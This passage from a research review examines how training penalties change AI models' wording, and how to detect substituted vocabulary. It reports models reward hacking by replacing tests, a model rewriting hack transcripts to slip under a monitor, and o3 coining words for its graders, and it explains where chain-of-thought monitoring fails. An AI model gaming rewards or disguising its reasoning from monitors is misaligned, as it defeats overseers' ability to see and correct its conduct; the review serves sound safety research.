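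They also tried a gentler approach, leaving flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. When a probe flagged the answers, this stopped the shift in internal activity, but some cheating answers stayed in training because the probe missed them. Even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in cheating. The filter removed only successful cheats. It kept failed attempts to replace the tests and correct solutions that replaced them unnecessarily, so training could still reinforce replacing the tests.

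The strongest penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of the runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a program that only printed a greeting. These failed the task but drew little or no penalty. Overall, only 12 of 670 runs collapsed this way.

Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they penalised a policy using an older kind of probe, which reads the model's activity after it is asked whether it answered truthfully. The policy submitted code less and less often, and the share of empty solutions rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360. Between steps 60 and 120, the penalty on honest solutions already averaged about 2 points, twice the reward for passing. Retraining the probe on more complete labels prevented most of the decline in submitted code. The theory also predicts that a policy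 penalised for every useful wording will leave the content out.

The most effective changes made honest work more likely to be rewarded. Wong and colleagues found that all the unmonitored runs cheated when the programming problems were hard, but only 60% did when the problems were easier. For the other two tasks, they combined easier prompts with a lower threshold for flagging answers and a more capable judge. In the medical task, agreement with patients' mistakes fell by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the rate of invention fell by 86 points. A probe with similar improvements reduced it by only 9 points, because it detected only about 30% of the inventions that emerged in training.

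### Penalties on the habits of a real reward model

All the programming experiments used tests as the main reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) instead used reward models trained on people's preferences. The researchers trained the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on mental health counselling and short stories. The reward model for counselling was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences.

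Every five training steps, another language model read 32 recent answers, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and could add one penalty to a list. A judge then checked every answer against the list and deducted half a point for each match. The researchers compared one such run with one ordinary run in each task, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

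In the ordinary counselling run, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. It grew similarly in the other run until a penalty on filler openings was added. Examples in that penalty included "Okay, so", "Nice." and "Sounds good". One of the four sample replies from the end of this second run opens with "Got it." This may be a substitute for "Okay", but one reply isn't enough to tell whether it became more common.

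Lectures were more persistent. The model that wrote the penalties first penalised unrequested scientific explanations at step 25. It then added penalties for explaining the rationale of an exercise at step 57, giving a short lecture on a symptom at step 102, explaining how a technique works at step 162, and explaining a technique before proposing it at step 177. A second check was supposed to reject any new penalty that overlapped with an active one. The policy may have kept moving its lectures into forms that the list didn't cover, like the AI in Yudkowsky's example that works through one drug after another. But the model that wrote the penalties may have split one habit across several of them, and Baldo and colleagues don't try to distinguish these explanations.

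The penalties improved the replies. By the end of training, counselling replies from the ordinary run matched more than four of the listed faults on average, compared with fewer than two in the penalised run. On a separate benchmark of counselling conversations, the penalised run scored 3.84 out of 6 and the ordinary run scored 3.39. The most common habits still appeared at low rates, but much of the padding disappeared with no obvious replacement. Padding carries little meaning, so a policy can drop it without needing a substitute.

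The stories also provide some evidence about spillover in a larger model, with 35 billion parameters. In the ordinary run, the share of reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model received only the finished stories. This shows that a reward on the output can greatly change what the model writes in its reasoning, but it isn't a case of a penalty spreading from the output to the reasoning.

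The model's wording also drifted without a penalty in Wong and colleagues' medical task, where phrases such as "You're absolutely right" became more common as the model learned to agree with patients. The reward compared diagnoses and gave no credit for such phrases.

### How often each response appeared

These studies rarely count substitutes, so it is possible to say which responses appeared in which experiments but not how likely each one is.

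Models most often evaded a penalty by leaving out the penalised content. This happened when GPT-4.1-mini penalised mentions of the checking program, when a penalty based on word statistics targeted code comments, and when the judge penalised admissions of faulty code. The empty solutions and useless programs produced under excessive penalties are extreme cases. Added justification appeared clearly in one set of runs, where 29% of the cheating answers came with explanations. The penalty on "ground truth" typically led to an ordinary synonym, and synonyms also appeared in some of the runs by Skaf and colleagues. A new code appeared only in other runs of theirs. Their model, unlike most of the others, needed its written reasoning to solve the task.

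A penalty could also work as intended. With the 22-feature detector, the policy cheated less and honestly solved the problem in about 33% of attempts, compared with 8% in runs without a penalty. The counselling replies in Baldo and colleagues' study also improved. In both cases, the penalties targeted a real fault in the answers.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the shortage of synonyms. A program runs just as well without its comments, and a model can look up a stored value without discussing it, so the policy lost no reward by leaving the words out. The experiments therefore didn't meet the first of the four conditions for evasive vocabulary, that the content earns reward elsewhere. None of them penalised a word like "overdose" in an answer while also rewarding a warning that requires the word.

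## Vocabulary changes seen in released models

People ask chatbots about drugs, sex and politics every day, and an answer that leaves out the content is little use to them. Evasive vocabulary is therefore more likely in a released chatbot than in code, which can pass its tests with or without comments. Outsiders can see a model's words, but almost never the reward that shaped them. In the best-documented case, the developer later examined its own reward.

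### OpenAI's goblins

After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1's release, and "gremlin" 52% more often, in metaphors. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed, since a single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless.

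The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the source. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality came with an instruction to be playful and to puncture pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The instruction alone might have explained this. To check the training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy style favoured answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because each comparison was within a single task, the result can't be explained by some tasks leading to more creature words than others. But the answers with those words may also have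 been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Replacing only the creature with a duller noun would have separated the effect of the word from that of the playfulness.

The habit didn't stay where OpenAI had rewarded it. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but as mentions rose under Nerdy, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also trains models to imitate answers that earlier models wrote. A search of these examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

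OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added a standing instruction against mentioning goblins and published a command for users who wanted them back. Of these measures, the instruction is the closest to a word penalty, but OpenAI gives no figures on whether GPT-5.5 mentioned imps or pixies instead.

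There is better evidence for what caused the goblins than for any other vocabulary change in a released model, but the cause was a bonus. The model had no penalty to avoid and no plain word became rarer, so the goblins are lexical drift. They show that a word habit learned from a reward can reach the public, spread beyond the prompts where the reward applied and persist in later models. A penalty acts through the same kind of update, so penalising "overdose" only in medical training might also change how a model writes about drugs in fiction.

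Such a change would be much harder to notice, because few users would complain that a chatbot had started to say "toxic dose". OpenAI took months to trace "goblin", even though the word is conspicuous in an answer about software.

### When graders read the reasoning by mistake

Developers often try to keep a model's chain of thought away from whatever assigns its reward, so that the model doesn't learn to censor it.

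In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, it had accidentally let the language models that graded the attempts read the reasoning too. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of the disclosure and published an assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

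OpenAI looked for damage in three ways. First, it compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. Second, it tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages, and it was no different when OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI didn't rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking. Third, it deliberately put pressure on the reasoning in separate experiments, for example to sound more confident. Various amounts of training weren't enough to change the reasoning, though all but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

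Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the accident probably did little harm. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for the tests to catch. For example, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of those, and the grader penalised only those cases, the penalty would fall on 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same.

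Because the training was very large, Redwood Research thinks that even a fraction of fifteen in a million could exceed the total amount of training in almost any published experiment on the question. The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to suppress such admissions at about 3%, and noted that the case wouldn't convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported its evidence selectively.

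A steady monitorability score also doesn't show whether a model's vocabulary changed. If a policy began to write "toxic dose" for "overdose" in its reasoning, a capable monitor would still understand it and the score wouldn't change. A steady score is evidence only that the wording doesn't hide the model's conduct from a monitor.

Anthropic had a larger accident of the same kind. It disclosed in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error occurred only in tasks using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of STEM problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In some cases, the reasoning reached preference models (reward models trained on comparisons), so the model could have lost reward for how its reasoning was worded. Anthropic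 doesn't know whether this significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

One of Anthropic's tests is evidence against a private code. Researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems as well as before. If it had relied on a hidden meaning in the original wording, the paraphrase should have made it less accurate. But the test covered only mathematics, where there is rarely a reason to use euphemisms.

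In a separate test, Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make them harder to detect. With one attempt, the rewriting reduced detection by 1 to 60%, but never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below it. Like the agents in Cai and colleagues' simulations, the model could find evasive wording when explicitly asked and given detailed feedback. Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor, so training didn't reward the model for learning this skill.

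Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an Anthropic error that came before the 8% one and affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of training. It also lists a miscommunication that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4. It describes a check for such errors that takes little effort, in which developers alter the reasoning, leave the rest of the attempt alone and see whether the reward changes.

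Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do, but that these accidents aren't the main reason. Anthropic's models don't sharply separate reasoning from answers, so pressure on the answers probably carries over to the reasoning, as in the feedback spillover experiments. If that is right, hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect its vocabulary.

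### "Watchers", "illusions" and mixed languages

The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contains the strangest vocabulary of any well-known model. It uses some ordinary words with unusual meanings, and some of it is close to gibberish, such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions".

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traced the ordinary words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The words were rare at first but became more common, and they increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review. The model also used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, as a label for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. In five test scenarios, it used that name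 more often than "OpenAI".

"Watchers" fails the test of form because an evasive term should replace the plain word, and the model's explicit talk of "reward" increased over the same period. A model that was hiding its thoughts about grading would be unlikely to write about reward more openly. Nobody has identified a penalty that could have caused the usage, either. The word still closely resembles algospeak, since it is an ordinary word in a new role, like "accountant" on TikTok, and it refers to the people a model might want to hide things from.

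The near-gibberish doesn't seem to be a way of hiding misconduct either. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, had earlier found that o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common when o3 answered difficult science questions than in tests of whether it would scheme. If they served to hide misconduct, they should be more common in the scheming tests.

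Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in the reasoning of GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops, and they often made sense in the middle of English sentences. In those cases a foreign word replaced an English one with the same meaning, but there is no sign that training penalised the English words.

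DeepSeek-R1 is an open reasoning model from China. Its developers added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, much as Magistral's developers did, and reported that this slightly reduced performance. The reward depended on the language of the words, so the model could earn it by writing the same thing in one language. The developers wanted this result and had no objection to the meaning.

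### Explanations for the odd words

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, lists six possible causes of strange language in chains of thought, and more than one could apply. Three are deliberate concealment, natural drift and conflict between habits the model has learned. The other three are that the odd text is a useful language, an accident or a kind of pause.

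In the first of these accounts, the model is developing a more efficient language for its own use. "Watchers" might be an early step, in which a familiar word takes on a narrower meaning that saves explanation. If so, removing the odd words should make the model much worse at its tasks, and the frequencies of the odd words should follow the same statistical law as those of words in human languages.

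On the accidental account, these words come from the crude way reinforcement learning assigns credit. When an attempt succeeds, training makes everything in it slightly more likely, including stray words that contributed nothing. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game. If this account is right, removing the words should barely affect performance, if at all.

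Meaningless filler might also help a model that is stuck, because writing a few hundred irrelevant words could move it away from a line of reasoning that wasn't working. In one o3 transcript, the model produces a run of repeated words, writes that it is going insane and should step back, and then answers the question.

Some of the gibberish attributed to DeepSeek-R1 probably didn't come from the model itself. The researcher Jozdien ran R1 on 100 graduate-level science questions through Targon, a company that hosts open models, and used GPT-4o to rate how illegible the reasoning was. nostalgebraist, another researcher, repeated the experiment with a different host, Novita, and published the comparison as *r1 cot illegibility revisited*.

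| Result for DeepSeek-R1 | Hosted by Targon | Hosted by Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses that scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Novita's version was clearer and more accurate, which suggests that Targon had set the model up badly. On the questions that produced the worst gibberish, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Jozdien accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, but replied that garbled reasoning might still help a model somewhat, though less than clear reasoning would. Hosting can't explain o3's vocabulary, since OpenAI runs that model itself.

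Models also seem poor at censoring their own reasoning on request. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, researchers asked models, for example, to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at such tasks 5% of the time, so a model trying to avoid a word in its reasoning would usually fail. But training can change a model's word choice without any such effort by the model, as it did with "ground truth" in the puzzle experiments.

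Bronson Schoen, who worked on both studies of o3, has said that the model's repetitive loops seem to come almost entirely from the safety training that followed its capabilities training. That stage put some direct pressure on the reasoning, though it did so through examples to imitate. It would be worth repeating the training without those examples, changing nothing else, which could show whether they caused the loops. Researchers would still have to show that the word "illusions" means something before they could call it evasive.

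### What Chinese models leave out

Some released models almost certainly avoid political subjects. China's rules for AI services bar politically sensitive content, which gives developers there a reason to train models to avoid it. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed, then compared the model's reasoning with its answers.

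R1 returned an error or a blank for only 12 topics. For another 72 (about 11%), its reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none of them. This never happened with 20 control topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage and global warming. Omissions were most common on topics about legal institutions, politics and history.

However, the measure counts keywords, so an answer that discussed a protest entirely in euphemisms would score the same as one that changed the subject. Qiu and colleagues describe the 72 answers as off-topic, and their published examples fit that description, so these answers omit the topic rather than discuss it in substitute words.

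To find finer changes, the researchers also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. "Government" was less frequent in R1's answer than in V3's for 77 of the broader topics and more frequent for 29. "Innovation" was more frequent for 49 topics and less frequent for 17. It is among the 500 most common words in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and the researchers suggest that R1 replaces critical language with official language.

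The counts are not enough to support that reading. V3 is a different model and received the reasoning as a prompt, so it may simply have repeated more of that reasoning. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which fit more naturally in a plan for a comment than in the comment itself. Even if R1 does favour "innovation", the word doesn't mean "government" or "transparency", so R1 isn't expressing the penalised meaning with a different word.

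R1's reasoning sometimes omits the same information as its answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested R1 on ten questions about Taiwan's status in Chinese and English. R1 failed every question in both languages, and its reasoning openly stated the official position as something it had to convey. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 often ended its reasoning as soon as it began, then refused or gave a long answer in line with official positions. Its reasoning was also empty before some short, harmless answers, so empty reasoning isn't a reliable sign of censorship.

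Other Chinese models avoid the same subjects in different ways. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models to the same sensitive questions. Qwen used the Communist Party's framing in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek in 78%. GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 questions in English but refused the ones about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong when asked in Chinese, so the refusals were evidently not due to missing information.

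Counting refusals can miss much of this. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23% of Chinese-language answers to political requests deflected without refusing, compared with 2% in English. The models sent users to official channels or qualified their replies so heavily that the replies didn't help. The language is softer, but the user still doesn't get the help they asked for, as when the paracetamol answer becomes "Please ask a pharmacist."

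Some of the avoidance may come from the companies that serve the models rather than from the models themselves. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, and attributes part of the apparent censorship to blocking by these companies. Such blocking can remove an answer without affecting how the model learned to write. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with them (83%) than with harmless political claims (70%).

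### Calmer stories and flatter summaries

Softening also occurs where nobody appears to have forbidden anything. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, used released versions of OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers publish it as it stood after each stage of training. The researchers cut short stories off partway, had each version continue them, and used a classifier to label the main emotion in every sentence. For 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, the shares were roughly these:

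| Emotion in the sentence | Human authors | Before post-training | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The untrained model was more melodramatic than the human authors, but training made it much less melodramatic than they were. Sadness and warmth changed much less after the first stage, so the model didn't become flat in every respect. In three other model families, the chat versions were also less emotionally charged than the base versions.

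It's unclear from the labels whether the trained model described the same quarrels in calmer words, which would keep the meaning, or wrote stories with fewer quarrels. Li and colleagues also decline to attribute the change to any particular reward. Raters may prefer conventional stories, or the example answers may contain a lot of businesslike prose that affects the fiction.

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the cause in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* by training two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Feedback training reduced the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores by 30–40% overall, so the summaries clustered closer to neutral. The models tended to replace phrases such as "deeply concerning" with plain statements of fact. Three annotators who read 50 pairs of summaries also found the feedback-trained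 ones more neutral.

Krasitskii and colleagues attribute most of the loss of emotion to the KL penalty, which is hard to accept. The reference policy was the more emotional model from before feedback training, so a stronger penalty should preserve emotion. Instead, variance fell as the penalty grew, from 0.210 in the reference policy to 0.184 with β = 0.05, 0.121 with β = 0.1 and 0.073 with β = 0.2. Something else in the training must have produced that trend, or the measurements don't measure what they appear to. The flattening may well be real, since it also appeared under another training method that doesn't use a separate reward model.

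A summary that reports a disaster without calling it one keeps the facts but loses the alarm. Whether this counts as replacing words while preserving their meaning depends on what the reward penalised. If raters marked down emotional words, the model has substituted neutral ones and kept the facts. If they marked down emotion itself, the model has dropped the penalised content, as it should under such a reward.

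### What outsiders can't determine without the reward

A chatbot that switches from "massacre" to "incident" when describing an event may have been pretrained mostly on official accounts, fine-tuned on example answers that used "incident", or trained with a reward that penalised "massacre". The company may also be filtering out every answer that contains "massacre", so that users see only the rest. The published text could look the same in all four cases, but "incident" is evasive vocabulary only if a penalty in training caused the switch.

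Anyone can run open-weight DeepSeek or Qwen models without the company's filter and compare an early version with a later one. But the released weights don't include the reward model, and successive versions usually differ in much more than one penalty.

OpenAI could check whether its reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins because it still had the reward and the answers from training. The same check would work for a penalised word such as "massacre", and the developer could then repeat the training without the penalty. OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant shows that a company can repeat at least some training to answer such a question. No developer has published a test like this for a sensitive word.

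## How to detect substituted vocabulary

Vocabulary is evasive if a model uses a word less often but still expresses its meaning, and the penalty caused the change. No single method can establish all three. Word counts are a natural place to start because they can reveal substitutes nobody thought to look for.

### Comparing word frequencies between checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The developer gives an early and a late checkpoint the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, and counts how often each word appears in the answers. If the prompts differed, a change in the questions could look like a change in the model's vocabulary.

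The difficulty is deciding which of several thousand differences in word use matter. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) tested simple measures on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate for each word from the other's, words such as "the" and "to" ranked highest, because the rates of very common words vary most by chance. Deleting common words beforehand would also have removed "her", which matters in a debate about abortion. Ratios instead favoured rare words. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times a Democrat's, which is informative, but for "April" they were 7.4 times.

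Their remedy is a log-odds ratio with a prior, divided by its own uncertainty. For a given word, let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be its counts in the early and late answers, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the total numbers of words. Then

δ = ln[(*y*₂ + *a*)/(*n*₂ + *A* − *y*₂ − *a*)] − ln[(*y*₁ + *a*)/(*n*₁ + *A* − *y*₁ − *a*)]

The prior adds *A* imaginary words to each side, of which *a* are the word being tested. If *a* is proportional to how common the word is in general, both checkpoints start from ordinary usage, and only the real counts can separate them. The variance of δ is roughly 1/(*y*₁ + *a*) + 1/(*y*₂ + *a*), and dividing δ by the square root of the variance gives a z-score. In the Senate speeches, this kind of prior removed "the" and "not" from the Republican top twenty and added "infant" and "brutal".

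Suppose each checkpoint writes 100,000 words, *A* is 10,000, and *a* comes from the word's frequency in both sets of answers together.

| Word | Early count | Late count | *a* | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "overdose" | 120 | 30 | 7.5 | −1.22 | −6.6 |
| "toxic" | 40 | 110 | 7.5 | 0.91 | 5.3 |
| "the" | 5,000 | 5,250 | 512.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| "overd0se" | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.04 | 1.3 |

The misspelling has by far the largest δ but the smallest z-score, because four occurrences are weak evidence. (The variance formula is only rough for counts this small.)

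A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is usually considered significant, and "the" would qualify. But that cutoff allows a false positive in one test out of 20, so about 500 of 10,000 words would pass even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate of 0.05 by the number of tests, which here raises the cutoff to about 4.6. "Overdose" and "toxic" still pass, but "the" doesn't. A developer who plans to check every candidate by hand might prefer a looser correction that limits the expected share of false positives in the list to, say, 10%. No correction is needed when testing a single word chosen before looking at the data.

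The z-score also assumes that each word is drawn independently, but an answer that mentions an overdose once will often mention it again. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) avoids this problem by counting the documents that contain a word, not the word's occurrences. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) takes another precaution, calculating the z-score separately on two benchmarks and ranking each word by the lower score. Neither precaution makes up for having only one training run. A large z-score shows that two checkpoints differ, but another run with the same penalty might have produced a different substitute.

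Word counts miss roundabout phrases, because all the words in "more than your liver can cope with" are common. Counting short phrases as well helps, as *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016) did with two-word phrases. Two-word counts would find "toxic dose", but they would find a longer paraphrase only if the policy kept repeating it. Counts also miss an old word in a new role unless its frequency changes noticeably.

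Rare coinages can disappear even earlier, when researchers clean their data. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), a study of "slave" and "servant" in nineteenth-century American newspapers, trained its model of word meanings only on words that appeared more than ten times. This cutoff is a sensible way to exclude scanning errors, but it would also exclude a rare coinage such as "overd0se".

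### Measuring the reward gap

A frequency list can't show whether "toxic" rose because "overdose" fell. A developer with access to the reward model can use the synonym swap proposed earlier to check whether the substitute earns a higher reward. The reward gap is the answer's score with the substitute minus its score with the original word, averaged over many good answers.

By the formula for the optimal policy, a gap of *g* should multiply the odds of the substitute against the original word by exp(*g*/β). In the earlier example, 70% of the reference policy's answers contained "overdose" and 20% contained "toxic dose", so "toxic dose" made up 22% of the uses of the two terms. With a gap of 0.5 and β = 0.5, its share should rise to about 44%.

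A better test would use a few hundred pairs of words and substitutes. The developer would measure the gap for each pair before training, then check whether substitutes with larger gaps spread further. The list has to include plausible substitutes that never caught on, so that the developer can compare them with the ones that did.

The swap itself can distort the result. A mechanical replacement may leave bad grammar, such as "an toxic dose", which lowers the score for an unrelated reason. A language model can rewrite the sentence properly, but it tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to reverse whether they began with a vowel. One misspelled review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it. GPT-4o had corrected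 the spelling without being asked, which made the reward model seem to dislike opening vowels.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o changed the same review back so that it began with a vowel again, and its reward score was still −5.6. The gap between the two rewritten versions is therefore zero, which is correct. This works if the rewriter makes the same stray changes in both directions and if those changes affect the score independently of the feature under test. To test "overdose", the developer would compare an answer rewritten to say "toxic dose" with that version changed back to say "overdose". Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost the researchers only about $60.

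The nearest published test on euphemisms used a toxicity scorer instead of a reward model. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, took 1,000 sentences on each of three subjects, replaced a plain term with slang, and scored both versions with Google's Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.209 to 0.178 for drugs and from 0.612 to 0.522 for sex, but only from 0.235 to 0.232 for weapons, so slang for weapons would have barely helped a writer trying to avoid a high score.

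Developers should also repeat the measurement during training. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used meaning-preserving edits to find comparisons that taught a reward model to rely on superficial features, and gave those comparisons less weight. The reward model scored 69.0 on a benchmark without this adjustment, 66.4 when they measured its sensitivity to the edits only once, before training, and 73.1 when they measured it repeatedly. Their reward model changed during training, whereas in RLHF the reward model usually stays fixed. But the policy's answers still change, so a gap measured on early answers may not hold for later ones.

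Nobody seems to have tested whether reward gaps predict which words spread. Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity carries over to a model trained against it. Measuring reward gaps also covers only the substitutes a researcher thinks to try, so it works best on candidates from a frequency comparison, along with some synonyms that didn't become more common.

### Tracking the word and the meaning separately

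Suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers to the same medical prompts from each checkpoint. A string search counts the answers that contain "overdose", and a judging model classifies each answer by whether it warns, in any wording, that the combined dose could be dangerous. By the end of training, the share of answers containing "overdose" has fallen from 40% to 2%. The judging model's classifications would indicate whether the answers still give the warning in other words or have stopped giving it.

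| Share of answers | Before training | After, if the policy substituted | After, if it dropped the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain "overdose" | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Give the warning in any wording | 41% | 38% | 3% |
| Give the warning without the word | At least 1% | At least 36% | At least 1% |

Nearly all the warnings in the middle column remained but were worded differently, while in the last column they disappeared along with the word. A real run could easily fall between these results. If 20% of the answers still gave the warning, the policy would have substituted other words in at least 18% of answers and lost the warning in about 21%. With 1,000 answers, a rate near 38% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the middle column's small fall from 41% could be chance.

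The judge needs a precise question with a checkable answer, such as "Does this answer warn that taking both products could exceed the safe dose of paracetamol?" If asked "Does this answer discuss overdoses?", the judge may search for the word "overdose", and both measurements would then fall whether the policy dropped the warning or only reworded it.

This comparison needs no list of substitutes, and it can detect a roundabout phrase even if the policy words it differently every time. But it can't detect behaviour that the policy no longer mentions. In the rigged-puzzle experiments, only a record of the model's commands showed that it was still reading the checking program. If a model acts as well as writes, the developer therefore has to track its actions too.

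Establishing that the penalty caused the change also requires a control run without it. If "overdose" falls from 40% to 34% in the control run, about 32 points of the 38-point fall in the penalised run are due to the penalty, and the other 6 would have happened anyway. Both conditions need several runs, because two runs with identical settings can differ by chance.

Any penalty, even one unrelated to overdoses, might change a policy's wording. A second control could penalise an unrelated word that is equally common in the answers. If "toxic dose" becomes more common only when the penalty falls on "overdose", and the reward gap also favours "toxic dose", other explanations are unlikely.

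### What moderation research offers

Platforms have had to find coded words for years without knowing in advance which words to look for. Some of their methods, which researchers developed for people's posts, could also work on a model's answers.

Zhu and colleagues' method finds euphemisms from context. It starts with a list of plain terms, such as the names of drugs, and a large collection of text, in their case 1.27 million Reddit posts. The method finds every sentence containing one of the terms and blanks out the term. A language model trained to fill gaps then guesses the missing word. If none of the listed terms is among its top five guesses, the method discards the sentence as uninformative. "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about anything, whereas a sentence about a former ___ addict is almost certainly about a drug. Finally, the method adds up each vocabulary word's probability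 across the remaining sentences and ranks the words by their totals, so words that fit in the same contexts as terms like "heroin" rank highest.

Zhu and colleagues found that 45% of the top 20 candidate euphemisms were correct for drugs and weapons, and 40% for sex. Some apparent errors were real slang missing from the official list they used to check the results. Identifying which drug a euphemism referred to was harder. The first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing.

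A developer could apply the method to a policy by taking sentences containing "overdose" from the reference policy, blanking out the word, and filling the gap with a model trained on the later checkpoint's answers. This model can only suggest single words from a fixed vocabulary, so it would not suggest "overd0se" or a whole phrase.

Altered spellings are easier to detect. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that disguises words with symbols, punctuation and rearranged syllables, and a multilingual model trained to find the results. The model's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it flags), was 0.88. The program generated the disguises, so those that people invent may be harder to detect. Chatbots rarely misspell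 words by accident, so even a dictionary check would find most of their altered spellings.

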